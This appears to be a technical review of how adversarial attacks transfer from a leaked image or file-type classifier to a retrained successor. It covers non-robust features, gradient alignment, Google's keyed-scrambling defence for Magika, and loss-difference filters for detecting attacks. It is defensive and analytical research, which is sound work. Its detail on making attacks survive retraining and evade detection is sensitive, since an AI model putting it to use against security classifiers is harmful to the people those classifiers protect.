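*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image datasets contain patterns that predict the correct label but are too faint for people to notice. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a classifier learns these patterns along with the visible ones. An attacker can reverse the faint patterns with a very small change to the image. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar faint patterns, so an attack on one carries over to the other.

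Their definitions use two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A *feature* is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget for each input:

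$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust* feature is useful but fails the second test. Suppose a lesion's outline has a correlation of 0.8 with the diagnosis, and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. The outline is robust because its correlation stays at 0.7 or above. If a faint texture has a correlation of 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the correlation can fall to −0.2, so that the texture indicates the wrong diagnosis.

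The main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues took ordinary training images and chose a new label for each at random. They perturbed each image until a standard classifier output the new label, then stored the image under that label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". To a person, the dataset looks almost entirely mislabelled. They then trained a new model on it and tested the model on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

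The new model classified real images with good accuracy. It must have learned this from the perturbations, because the visible shapes in its training set had almost no relation to the labels. Ilyas and colleagues had calculated the perturbations on a different model, and random quirks of that model's weights would have taught the new one nothing about real animals. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish real cats from real dogs.

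This experiment is stronger evidence for inheritance than a high transfer rate, which shows only that two models make the same mistake. The experiment also gives a reason for the mistake that doesn't depend on either model's weights. A successor that ignored the faint patterns would avoid the weakness but lose information that helps it on ordinary images.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) goes further, arguing that the fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones, and uses this connection to produce targeted attacks that transfer very effectively. If this is right, an owner would find it even harder to train a successor that keeps one kind of feature without the other.

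### Nakkiran's counterexample

The experiment shows that ordinary attacks contain shared features, but an attack could also contain other things. In 2019 Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one model but don't transfer to others. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that these examples don't exploit non-robust features, and that a model trained on them therefore doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. They say their account describes one cause of adversarial examples and accept that there may be others.

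Nakkiran's construction proves that a model can have weaknesses of its own, which a retrained model need not inherit. It doesn't show how much ordinary attacks depend on them, because Nakkiran looked for perturbations that wouldn't transfer. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) likewise concerns attacks designed to work on some models and fail on others, whereas an attacker who holds a leaked model wants attacks that also work on its successor.

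PGD makes whatever changes lower the leaked model's loss, whether they exploit a pattern in the data or a quirk of the weights. An ordinary attack therefore probably exploits both, and on the successor it keeps the effect of exploiting shared patterns but loses most of the rest. This would reconcile Ilyas and colleagues' result with the overfitting case, and the drop in the attack's effectiveness would depend on how much it relied on each kind of weakness.

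### The file-type classifier behind Gmail

The experiments so far used small research datasets. Nasr and colleagues tested Magika, the Google file-type classifier whose drop from 90% to 35% was evidence for overfitting in the previous section. Gmail was running the same weights that Google had published, so they looked for a private version that attacks on the published one wouldn't fool. An owner needs the same thing after a leak. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the architecture and the training code, and they trained the attacker's models on 20 million files similar to Google's own.

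The simplest remedy was to retrain with a new random seed, which produced the drop to 35%. An attacker could largely reverse that drop by fitting each attack to several retrained models at once, and even one additional model helped considerably.

The drop is evidence of overfitting, but the recovery implies that retraining left almost all of the weakness in the private version, since attacks made without access to its weights worked nearly as well as attacks made with it. Some changes worked on both versions, but the single-model attack had failed to find them.

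Changing the architecture gave more protection than changing the seed. When Nasr and colleagues varied the number and size of the network's layers, attacks made on a single published model succeeded notably less often than when the architectures matched. The attacker could again improve the odds by training several models with varied designs, although Nasr and colleagues say this can't guarantee success against an owner with a lot of computing power. Ding and colleagues warn that a difficult task may have only a few designs that perform well, so an owner who relies on changing the architecture could run out of them after a few leaks. They add that a change of design doesn't reduce transfer in any principled way.

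Nasr and colleagues next changed which bytes the private model reads from each file, shifting each segment by up to a few hundred bytes. Attacks made on a single model then succeeded much less often. An attacker could still raise the success rate above 90% by training up to 4,096 models with different byte selections, and an attacker who first worked out the likely selection needed fewer models.

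They also tried two changes to training. In the first, they trained the private model on adversarial examples. It resisted small attacks, but attacks larger than those it had trained on succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes and to below 90% when they changed fifteen. In the second, they adjusted the published model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This reduced transfer from a single model, but an attacker who trained more models in the same way recovered much of the lost transfer. The owner of a leaked model would also have to make this adjustment before the leak.

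The defence that Google deployed scrambles the input with a secret key. Before a file's 1,536 bytes reach the classifier, they pass in blocks of 16 through one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that normally applies at least ten rounds. The classifier learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. In the main test, the attacker trained 512 models with other keys and seeds and attacked all of them together. With 50 bytes changed, only 20% of these attacks succeeded on the private model. With ordinary retraining, attacks made on a single model had succeeded 35% of the time with only ten bytes changed.

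Even the 20% may overstate how much transferred, because changing that many bytes at random also causes some errors. Nasr and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the remaining success. The scrambling can't be increased much, because further rounds make the classifier much less accurate on ordinary files. The defence also fails against an attacker who has both the weights and the key, so an owner whose protected model leaked would need a successor with a new key. The test measured something close to this case, since none of the attacker's models had the target's key.

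The success of the scrambling fits the shared-feature explanation well. Versions with different seeds read the same bytes and can learn the same fragile patterns from them, whereas versions with different keys receive different inputs from the same file. A change that imitates a useful pattern for one key may therefore not do so for another. It is unclear how much scrambling would help image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues think it works for Magika because file types differ so much, and they warn that it could greatly reduce accuracy on harder tasks.

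### Where the two cases agree and part

Under both the inheritance and overfitting accounts, attacks transfer between versions but lose some effectiveness. The accounts differ on how much. A new seed lowered the attack success rate by about three percentage points in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment and by 55 in the Magika study. Much of this difference is probably due to the limits on the attacks, since the digit attacks could change every pixel by a large amount and the Magika attacks could change only ten bytes. The evidence for inheritance also usually consists of success rates, while the evidence for overfitting is mainly the loss, which can rise a good deal even if the attack still succeeds.

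They also disagree about whether an owner can rely on this drop in the attacks' success rate. An attacker with a larger budget, or with the data and computing power to train more models, can recover much of the success rate, and the owner usually can't know which attackers have these means. Shan and colleagues' filter can work even if the old attacks still succeed, because it depends only on their having a noticeably higher loss on the successor.

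## What decides how much of an attack survives

How much weaker an attack is on the successor depends on whether the attacker's search stopped at the edge of the perturbation budget or at a minimum inside it, and on how the two models' loss surfaces differ at that point. Basic calculus gives the size of the drop in each case.

### An attack at the edge of the budget

To keep the algebra simple, let the budget $\epsilon$ limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. Suppose also that the budget is so small that the loss is almost linear around the original photograph. The best targeted attack then changes the photograph in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, until the perturbation reaches length $\epsilon$.

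Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the leaked model's and the successor's loss at the original photograph. The attacker has only $g_1$, so the perturbation is

$$\delta_1 = -\epsilon \, \frac{g_1}{\lVert g_1 \rVert}$$

The successor's loss falls by this step multiplied by the successor's own slope:

$$\epsilon \, \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert} = \epsilon \, \lVert g_2 \rVert \cos\theta$$

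where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the successor's weights would follow $g_2$ and lower the loss by $\epsilon \lVert g_2 \rVert$. The transferred attack therefore keeps a share of the best possible change equal to $\cos\theta$. Demontis and colleagues derived this result for untargeted attacks and called the cosine the *gradient alignment*.

With a budget of 0.5 and a successor whose gradient has length 2, the best attack lowers the loss by 1.0. If the gradient alignment is 0.3, the transferred attack lowers it by 0.3, which leaves an optimality gap of 0.7. The steepness of the leaked model's surface makes no difference, because the attacker uses the full budget either way.

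Two unrelated directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so an alignment of 0.3 is about 100 times higher than chance would typically produce. The two models in this example would share a great deal, but the attack would still lose 70% of its effect. The inheritance and overfitting explanations can therefore both be correct for the same pair of models.

The attack succeeds only if it lowers the loss enough to change the successor's prediction. If the successor switches to "melanoma" once the loss has fallen by 0.25, the transferred attack works. If the loss has to fall by 0.5, the transferred attack fails, although a direct attack would succeed. If the loss is linear, a transferred attack lowers it exactly as much as a direct attack with a budget of $\epsilon\cos\theta$, here 0.15. The attacker can make up for poor alignment with a larger budget, but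 would need about 1.67 instead of 0.5 to match the direct attack.

PGD usually works with a limit on each pixel value, and the share is then slightly different. The attacker moves every value by the full budget in the direction that suits the leaked model. This helps on pixels where the two gradients have the same sign and hurts on the others, so the share kept is

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{sign}(g_{1,i}) \, g_{2,i}}{\sum_i |g_{2,i}|}$$

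In the earlier linear example, all the weights were the same size and 30% of the signs differed, so the attack kept 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, or 40%, of its effect.

If the attacker can change only a few features, the outcome is closer to all or nothing. The attacker picks the features that most affect the leaked model's output, and those features may hardly affect the successor's. This may partly explain why ten-byte attacks on Magika lost so much of their effectiveness when the seed changed.

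### An attack at a minimum inside the budget

When the search ends at a true minimum inside the budget, the leaked model's gradient there is zero, and the effect of retraining depends on how the surface curves. An elementary calculation shows how. Take a single direction, let $u$ be the distance from the attacked image, and suppose the leaked model's loss is a parabola with its lowest point at the attack:

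$$\ell_1(u) = m + \tfrac{k}{2}u^2$$

The curvature $k$ is large for a sharp minimum and small for a flat one.

First, let the successor's surface have the same shape but lie a distance $s$ to one side:

$$\ell_2(u) = m + \tfrac{k}{2}(u-s)^2$$

The old attack, at $u = 0$, now has a loss of $m + ks^2/2$, while the lowest loss is still $m$. The optimality gap is therefore $ks^2/2$, so the same shift $s$ produces a larger gap at a sharper minimum, where $k$ is larger. Shan and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 describes a shift of this kind, because an offset in the successor's output moves the parabola of squared loss sideways.

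Now suppose that the successor's surface stays in place but tilts by a slope $g$:

$$\ell_2(u) = m + \tfrac{k}{2}u^2 + gu$$

Suppose the attacker's loss on the successor, near the old attack, is $m + gu + ku^2/2$, where $u$ is the displacement from the old attack, $g$ is the slope there and $k > 0$ is the curvature. The loss is lowest at $u = -g/k$, where it equals $m - g^2/(2k)$. The old attack, at $u = 0$, has a loss of $m$, so it is worse than the best nearby attack by $g^2/(2k)$. For a given slope, this gap is larger when the minimum is flatter, because $k$ is smaller.

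| Change in the successor | Optimality gap | Flat minimum ($k=1$) | Sharp minimum ($k=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of $s=1$ | $ks^2/2$ | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Tilt of $g=1$ | $g^2/(2k)$ | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Both formulas give the gap as the square of the successor's slope at the attacked image, divided by $2k$. Shifting the valley by 1 puts the attack on a slope of 4 if the valley is sharp and 1 if it is flat. A tilt adds the same slope to both, but the flat valley's new minimum is four times as far from the old attack and further below it.

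In many dimensions, the total gap is the sum of the gaps in the separate directions, so tiny shifts can matter. If $k=1$ and the surface shifts by 0.02 in each of 3,072 directions, the total gap is about 0.61.

An owner who compares the two versions' losses on the attacked image also sees different results after a shift and a tilt. After a shift, the difference in loss equals the gap. After the tilt above, the difference is zero, because the old attack works as well as before and only the successor's best attack has improved. If the surface instead pivots about the original photograph, where the versions tend to agree, the loss on the attacked image can rise or fall.

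A tilt through the attacked image has little effect on an attack whose loss is already near zero, because the loss can hardly go any lower. The example with $k=1$ only makes sense if $m$ is at least 0.5. Many PGD attacks reach a probability of almost 100% on the leaked model, so a large gap for these attacks must come from a higher loss on the successor.

### What follows for claims about flatness

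*Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a prevailing belief that adversarial examples transfer better when the loss around them is flat. It uses a theoretical limit on transfer to argue that flatness doesn't guarantee transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) presents experiments that support the belief but acknowledges that the theory behind it is underexplored.

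The parabolas suggest why a general proof is hard to find. Flatness helps if retraining mainly shifts the surface by a distance that doesn't depend on the curvature. It makes the gap larger if retraining mainly adds a slope. Real retraining probably does both. If the shifts and tilts are independent, average zero and have typical sizes $s$ and $g$, the average gap is

$$\frac{ks^2}{2} + \frac{g^2}{2k}$$

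The average gap is smallest when the curvature $k$ equals $g/s$, so by this measure the flattest minimum isn't the best place for an attack. When $s$ and $g$ are both 1, the average gap is 1.0 at a curvature of 1 and about 2.1 at a curvature of 4 or ¼.

Attackers care more about whether an attack succeeds than about the gap between its loss and that of the best attack on the successor. Success depends on the successor's loss at the attacked image. If the loss surface tilts about that image, the loss there stays the same but the gap grows. A flat attack can therefore succeed more reliably than a sharp one and still fall further short of the best attack. Experiments that count successes may favour flat attacks without showing that they are closer to optimal.

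### Three measures of transfer

Demontis and colleagues used their first-order result to define three quantities that researchers can measure on real models. They call the model used to craft the attack the *surrogate* and the model under attack the *target*. Here, the leaked model is the surrogate and its successor is the target.

The *size of the target's input gradients*, $S$, is the length of $g_2$. It measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack with a small budget, whichever surrogate the attacker used. Models with more regularisation, a training penalty on complicated functions, tend to have smaller gradients. For one type of classifier, Demontis and colleagues give average sizes of 0.16 for a complex version and 0.08 for a simpler one. By the formula above, an attack with the same alignment would change the simpler version's loss half as much.

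The *gradient alignment*, $R$, is the cosine from the formula. The owner can compute it with one gradient from each version, without running an attack. The attacker can't, because computing it requires the successor's weights.

The third measure, $V$, is the variance of the loss at a fixed attacked input when someone retrains the surrogate on different samples of data:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}[\ell]^2$$

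The averages are taken over the retrained models. If the variance is high, the surrogate's loss surface depends heavily on the particular data it was trained on, and another model's surface may not have the same minimum.

The variance applies more directly after a leak, because the successor may come from the same training procedure as the leaked model. If the two versions are independent results of that procedure, the square of their loss difference averages $2V$ on any input that nobody has tuned to either of them. A variance of 0.02, for example, means a typical loss difference of about 0.2 in either direction. An owner who uses loss differences to recognise attacks has to distinguish them from this ordinary variation. Demontis and colleagues' measure includes the effect of new training data, so it probably overstates the variation for an owner who reuses the old data.

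In the early digit experiments, attacks transferred better in one direction than the other. Gradient alignment alone can't explain this, because a cosine is the same in both directions. The difference comes from the size of the gradients. At an alignment of 0.3, a transferred attack has 30% of the effect of one made on the target itself, which may be enough to change the label if the target's gradients are large but not if they are small.

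### Tests on digits and Android malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the measures on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on another 5,900, attacked 1,000 test images, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines (SVMs) with straight and curved boundaries, and small neural networks, each in two versions, one with weak or no regularisation and one with stronger regularisation. The attacks were untargeted, and the budget limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

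Some of these pairs resemble a leaked model and its successor because the surrogate and target had the same design and settings but different training images. The table shows results for six of them at a budget of 2. The last column is the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct attack.

| Model | Gradient alignment | Errors under direct attack | Errors under transferred attack | Share kept |
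|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak regularisation | 0.14 | 100% | 27% | 0.27 |
| Linear SVM, strong regularisation | 0.88 | 79% | 70% | 0.89 |
| Curved SVM, weak regularisation | 0.67 | 81% | 48% | 0.59 |
| Curved SVM, strong regularisation | 0.87 | 66% | 53% | 0.80 |
| Neural network, no regularisation | 0.65 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Neural network, regularised | 0.80 | 73% | 58% | 0.79 |

Except in the first row, the share kept is within 0.08 of the gradient alignment. But the formula predicts a share of the change in loss, and error rates need not follow it so closely. With a budget of 1, the shares were mostly lower. With a budget of 5, five of the six transferred attacks caused errors at least 99% of the time, and even the badly aligned linear SVMs reached 83%. Gradient alignment therefore matters most for small budgets, as the first-order argument implies.

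In the table, stronger regularisation made every model harder to attack directly, but for the linear SVMs it raised the success of transferred attacks from 27% to 70%. The strongly regularised SVMs were so alike that an attack on one worked nearly as well on the other. For the neural networks, the gain in robustness and the increase in similarity almost cancelled out. An owner who regularises a model more strongly to make it robust may therefore gain little protection after a leak.

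Across all pairs of surrogate and target, gradient alignment correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of errors from transferred attacks to errors from direct attacks, at a budget of 1. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, was 0.72. At a budget of 5, alignment correlated at 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbation made on the surrogate and the one made directly on the target.

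The linear SVMs illustrate the effect of gradient size. Alignment between the weakly and strongly regularised versions was about the same in both directions, at 0.35 and 0.32. With a budget of 2, attacks made on the weakly regularised version caused errors in the strongly regularised one 11% of the time, while attacks in the opposite direction caused errors 80% of the time. A transferred attack with an alignment of 0.32 and a budget of 2 should do about as much as a direct attack with a budget of 0.64. That is plenty against the weakly regularised version. Direct attacks with a budget of 1 caused errors in that version 96% of the time, but in the strongly regularised version only 19% of the time.

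Demontis and colleagues measured the variance by retraining the surrogates on ten different training sets. Attacks made on high-variance surrogates transferred less well. For each type of model, the more regularised version was the better surrogate. With a budget of 2, attacks made on the strongly regularised linear SVM caused errors 69% of the time, averaged over all targets, compared with 22% for the weakly regularised one. For neural networks, the figures were 66% and 56%. After a leak, the attacker can't choose how much regularisation the owner used, but could train a smoother surrogate on similar data.

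Random forests, which classify an input by passing it through many decision trees, were an exception. They have no useful gradients, yet attacks with a budget of 1 from almost any surrogate made them misclassify about half of the digits. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and an attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will cross many thresholds like this one, even if its direction matches the target poorly.

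The second test used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is represented by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, and Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features. They used 30,000 apps to train the surrogates and targets, then attacked 1,000 malicious apps. The attacker could add up to 30 features but couldn't remove any, because removing one might have stopped the malware from working.

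The main findings held, but the correlations were weaker. When the attacker added five features, gradient alignment had a correlation of 0.69 and a rank correlation of 0.48 with the ratio of transferred to direct success. With 30 added features, gradient alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the similarity of the perturbations. The link with success was probably weaker because the cosine uses all 5,000 features, while the attack depends on only a handful. Random forests also held up much better here, because so few changes were unlikely to affect every tree.

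These correlations don't prove that alignment causes transfer, since models with similar gradients might also share some other weakness that causes it. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) tested the causal claim by training models so that their gradients pointed in different directions. Attacks that fooled one model then tended not to fool the other, which supports the view that alignment is a significant cause.

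### A bound on the successor's loss

The measures so far describe particular pairs of models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove an upper limit on an attack's average loss over all the targets it might face. They define the loss so that a low value means a successful attack, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The attacker holds $K$ surrogates, drawn at random from a larger family of possible surrogates. In its simplest version, the bound requires a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and for an attacked input $z$ it is

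$$L_T(z) \leq L_K(z) + \Big[\max_{\lVert e \rVert_2 \leq \rho} L_K(z+e) - L_K(z)\Big] + \Delta + C$$

$L_T(z)$ is the average loss over the possible targets. The first term on the right, $L_K(z)$, is the average loss on the attacker's surrogates. A thorough search can bring it close to zero.

The term in square brackets is the *sharpness*, the largest increase in the surrogates' loss that can result from moving the attacked input by at most $\rho$. For the parabola above, the sharpness equals $k\rho^2/2$, the gap after a shift of $\rho$. The term therefore covers the kind of mismatch that flatness helps with.

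The third term, $\Delta$, is the discrepancy between the surrogate and target families. It is the largest difference between an attack's average losses on the two families, taken over all attacks within the budget that do well on the surrogate family. Zheng and colleagues consider only these successful attacks because differences elsewhere don't affect transfer. They also derive versions that can give the discrepancy less weight but add a term that grows with the loss allowed on the surrogates.

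If the owner trains the successor by the same procedure and on the same kind of data as the leaked model, the two families are identical and the discrepancy is zero. Changing the architecture, training method or data makes the discrepancy positive. The attacker can't measure it without access to possible successors.

The last term, $C$, allows for the possibility that the attacker's surrogates are unrepresentative of their family, much like the margin of error in an opinion poll. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, where the attacker or researcher chooses $\delta$. For inputs with $d$ dimensions and a budget of $\epsilon$ for each pixel value,

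$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{d}}\right)^2\right) + \ln\frac{K}{\delta} + \text{remainder}}{2(K-1)}}$$

Zheng and colleagues found evidence that sharpness and discrepancy both matter. They attacked 31 image classifiers using four kinds of surrogate: convolutional and transformer-like networks, each trained either in the ordinary way or on adversarial examples. Their attack succeeded 46.1% of the time on average, and 43.6% without the search for flat regions.

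Removing one kind of surrogate usually weakened attacks on targets of that kind more than attacks on other targets. Without ordinary convolutional networks among the surrogates, success against such networks fell from 80.3% to 47.8%. The drop for ordinary transformer-like networks was smaller, from 42.6% to 35.2%. Zheng and colleagues also found that surrogates with ordinary training contributed little to attacks on adversarially trained targets, and vice versa. They conclude that the training method affects a model's weaknesses more than its architecture does. This suggests that changing how the successor is trained could make its weaknesses differ more from the leaked model's than changing its architecture would.

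### Numbers in the bound

An attacker with one leaked model has $K=1$, so the confidence term divides by $2(K-1)=0$ and the bound gives no limit. Yao and colleagues' theory produced a finite number for a single model, but it was too large to be useful.

Eight leaked versions don't help much. CIFAR10 images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $d$ is 3,072. Let the sharpness radius $\rho$ equal the budget and let $\delta$ be 0.05. Leaving out the remainder,

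$$C \approx \sqrt{\frac{1{,}105 + 5}{14}} \approx 8.9$$

The loss can't exceed 1, so an upper limit of about 9 doesn't constrain it. Under the same assumptions, the attacker would need about 570 independently trained versions to reduce the confidence term to 1, and many more to make it small. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, which used 200 surrogates and much larger images, the term is about 15 if the radius is again set equal to the budget.

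A larger sharpness radius reduces the confidence term but makes the sharpness term harder to keep small. The budget applies to each pixel value, while the radius is a Euclidean length, so a radius equal to the budget covers a very small neighbourhood. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by the full budget has a length of about 55 times the budget. With eight models and that radius, the confidence term falls to about 0.63. But the neighbourhood then includes the original photograph, where the attack's loss is near its maximum, and the total still exceeds 1.

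Few radii between these extremes could make the bound useful. The confidence term drops below 1 only when the radius is more than about 13 times the budget, and the attack would then have to survive the worst possible change of that length on the surrogates. For a leaked model and its successor, the bound can help in choosing what to measure, but it can't predict a transfer rate.

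## Whether a stronger attack loses more

An attacker with a leaked model can strengthen an attack by running more steps of PGD, allowing a larger perturbation, or continuing until the model is almost certain of the wrong label. This might fit the perturbation more closely to the leaked model's weights, so that more of its effect disappears on the successor. Alternatively, it might make the attack more likely to work on the successor by pushing the example further past the decision boundary, like the enlarged perturbations in the early digit experiments.

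### Breaches survived against weak and strong attacks

The main evidence for the first view comes from Shan and colleagues, who tested their loss-difference filter against repeated leaks. The table gives the average number of leaks their defence withstood before more than 20% of attacks succeeded.

| Task | PGD, 1 step | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
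| CIFAR10 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin cancer | none given | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | none given | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

The defence survived about two more leaks against the stronger attacks, CW and EAD, than against PGD. The standard deviations were between 0.5 and 1.0, so this difference is probably real. The defence also survived more leaks when PGD had a larger budget. The paper concludes that stronger attacks overfit the leaked versions more, which makes them easier to detect.

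They say the same about the number of steps, but their figures hardly support it. On CIFAR10 the results differ by at most 0.4, while the standard deviation for PGD on that task was 0.7. The number of leaks survived rises on all four tasks between 10 and 100 steps, but only by 0.1 to 0.3. The single-step attack, which is the weakest, has the highest PGD figure on both tasks where they report one.

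One likely reason is that an attack counts as a success only if it transfers and gets past the filter. A crude attack that rarely transfers makes the defence look good, even when the attack hasn't overfitted. So the number of leaks the defence survives doesn't by itself measure how much of an attack's effect was lost on the successor.

### How many steps an attacker should take

Early experiments supported the overfitting view. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found multi-step attacks "somewhat less transferable" than single-step ones and recommended single steps against a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) similarly reports that a plain iterated attack made on Inception-v3, an image classifier, succeeded less and less often on other models as the number of steps rose from 1 to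 10. But a version with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, kept a high success rate. More steps therefore didn't have to reduce transfer, and the loss came partly from how the attack searched.

Comparing one step to ten is also difficult because the ten-step attack often makes a smaller change overall. Experimenters often set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so a single step moves every pixel value to the edge of its budget. With ten steps, a value whose slope changes sign partway turns back and ends short of the edge. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) tries to make the comparison fair by making the single step as long as all the small steps combined. It proves that multi-step perturbations still involve stronger interactions, and it interprets their lower transfer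 as overfitting.

Later experiments used many more steps, which often improved transfer up to a point. In *LGV* (2022), attacks on a single network transferred best to each of the eight target models after about 50 steps. *Face-Off* (2020) compared 100 and 800 steps of CW on face-recognition models and found better transfer with 800.

Targeted attacks in particular need many steps, because they have to reach one chosen label. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) gives results for targeted attacks made on a ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3. One attack, Admix, mixes parts of other images into the input during the search. It succeeded 1.4% of the time after 10 steps, 5.7% after 100 and 5.8% after 400. When the researchers modified Admix to search for a flat region of the loss surface, the success rates were 0.6%, 14.6% and 17.1%.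 The original version gained almost nothing after 100 steps, while the modified version continued to improve slowly.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the same levelling off on commercial models that accept both images and text. Average success on six models rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, chance could explain much of the change after 300 steps, but the earlier gain of 16 points is much too large for chance.

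### Why confidence helps

The untargeted attacks that Demontis and colleagues analysed raise the loss as far as the budget allows, instead of stopping once the label changes. Shan and colleagues instead capped the probability that the leaked versions gave the wrong label under PGD attacks, which almost always reached 100% with ordinary PGD. With a cap of 90%, fewer than 20% of the attacks transferred on three of the four tasks. With a cap of 95%, the transfer rate was still below 20% on the skin-cancer task.

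That may seem odd, because a probability of 0.95 already means a loss of only 0.05, and the attacker can hardly lower it further. But the loss hides how far the attack has gone past the boundary. A better measure is the target label's lead, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Suppose that moving to the successor costs every attack 4 units of lead:

| Probability on leaked model | Lead on leaked model | Lead on successor | Probability on successor |
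|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | −1.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 0.995 |

The first attack fails and the third succeeds easily, although their losses on the leaked model differ by only 0.05. Of the two attacks that transfer in this example, the more confident one also has the smaller loss difference. If retraining always reduced an attack's lead by a fixed amount, stronger attacks would be harder for a filter to detect. Shan and colleagues found the reverse, so their result needs another explanation.

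### Two outcomes that can rise together

The two views are compatible if a stronger attack transfers more often and also has a larger average loss difference when it does. This can happen even if no single attack becomes worse on the successor. For example, a weak and a strong attack on the same four photographs might both bring the leaked model's probability for "melanoma" close to 1. On the successor, the weak attack might produce probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20, and the strong one 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55.

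Only the first two weak attacks transfer, and their average loss difference is about 0.16. All four strong attacks transfer, but their average is about 0.36 because two of them only just succeed. A researcher who looked only at successful attacks might conclude that the strong attack had overfitted more, even though it is at least as good on every photograph. A larger loss difference for CW than for PGD is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting than it appears.

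Shan and colleagues adapted three existing training methods that try to prevent transfer between versions but don't include a filter, so the number of leaks survived depends only on how well attacks transfer. Averaged over the three methods and four tasks, the versions survived 1.14 leaks against PGD, 0.82 against CW and 0.85 against EAD. CW and EAD did better than PGD in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. With Shan and colleagues' filter, the order reversed, and the averages were 7.5 leaks against PGD, 9.9 against CW and 9.4 against EAD.

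We would expect this if the stronger attacks transfer better but have a larger loss difference. But the differences without a filter are small, and Shan and colleagues don't report their spread. Some of these methods also train the versions on simple single-step attacks, which might leave them especially weak against CW and EAD.

Attacks also transferred better with a larger budget in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which tested PGD attacks made on ordinary CIFAR10 classifiers against a separately trained ResNet50. As the budget rose from 4 to 8 and then 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the success rate of untargeted attacks rose from 54.3% to 79.9% and then 92.8%, and that of targeted attacks rose from 18.3% to 39.4% and then 55.7%. Poorer transfer is therefore unlikely to explain why Shan and colleagues' defence survived more leaks at larger budgets. The filter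 must have caught a larger share of the attacks that did transfer.

A larger budget can lower the loss difference. In the earlier linear example, where 30% of the weights had opposite signs, raising the budget from 6 to 8 would lower the loss difference from about 0.26 to 0.09, because the successor would be more certain of "melanoma". Real attacks seem to behave differently, either because a larger budget adds many narrow successes or because the extra changes suit only the leaked model. Shan and colleagues' results don't separate these explanations. A researcher could do so by recording the successor's loss on the same photographs as the attack gets stronger, including those where the attack fails.

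### Surrogates that stopped training early

The shape of the leaked model's loss surface may matter more than the effort put into the attack. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained CIFAR10 classifiers for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy after each one. They then made untargeted attacks on the saved copies and tested those attacks on separately trained models.

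One of the tested pairs closely resembles a leaked model and its successor, since both models were ResNet18 networks trained on the same data. A plain iterated attack made on the fully trained surrogate cut the target's accuracy from 94.8% to 22.4%, while the same attack made on the best partly trained copy cut it to 2.2%. When the target was GoogLeNet, which has a different design, the two attacks cut accuracy to 35.4% and 5.6%.

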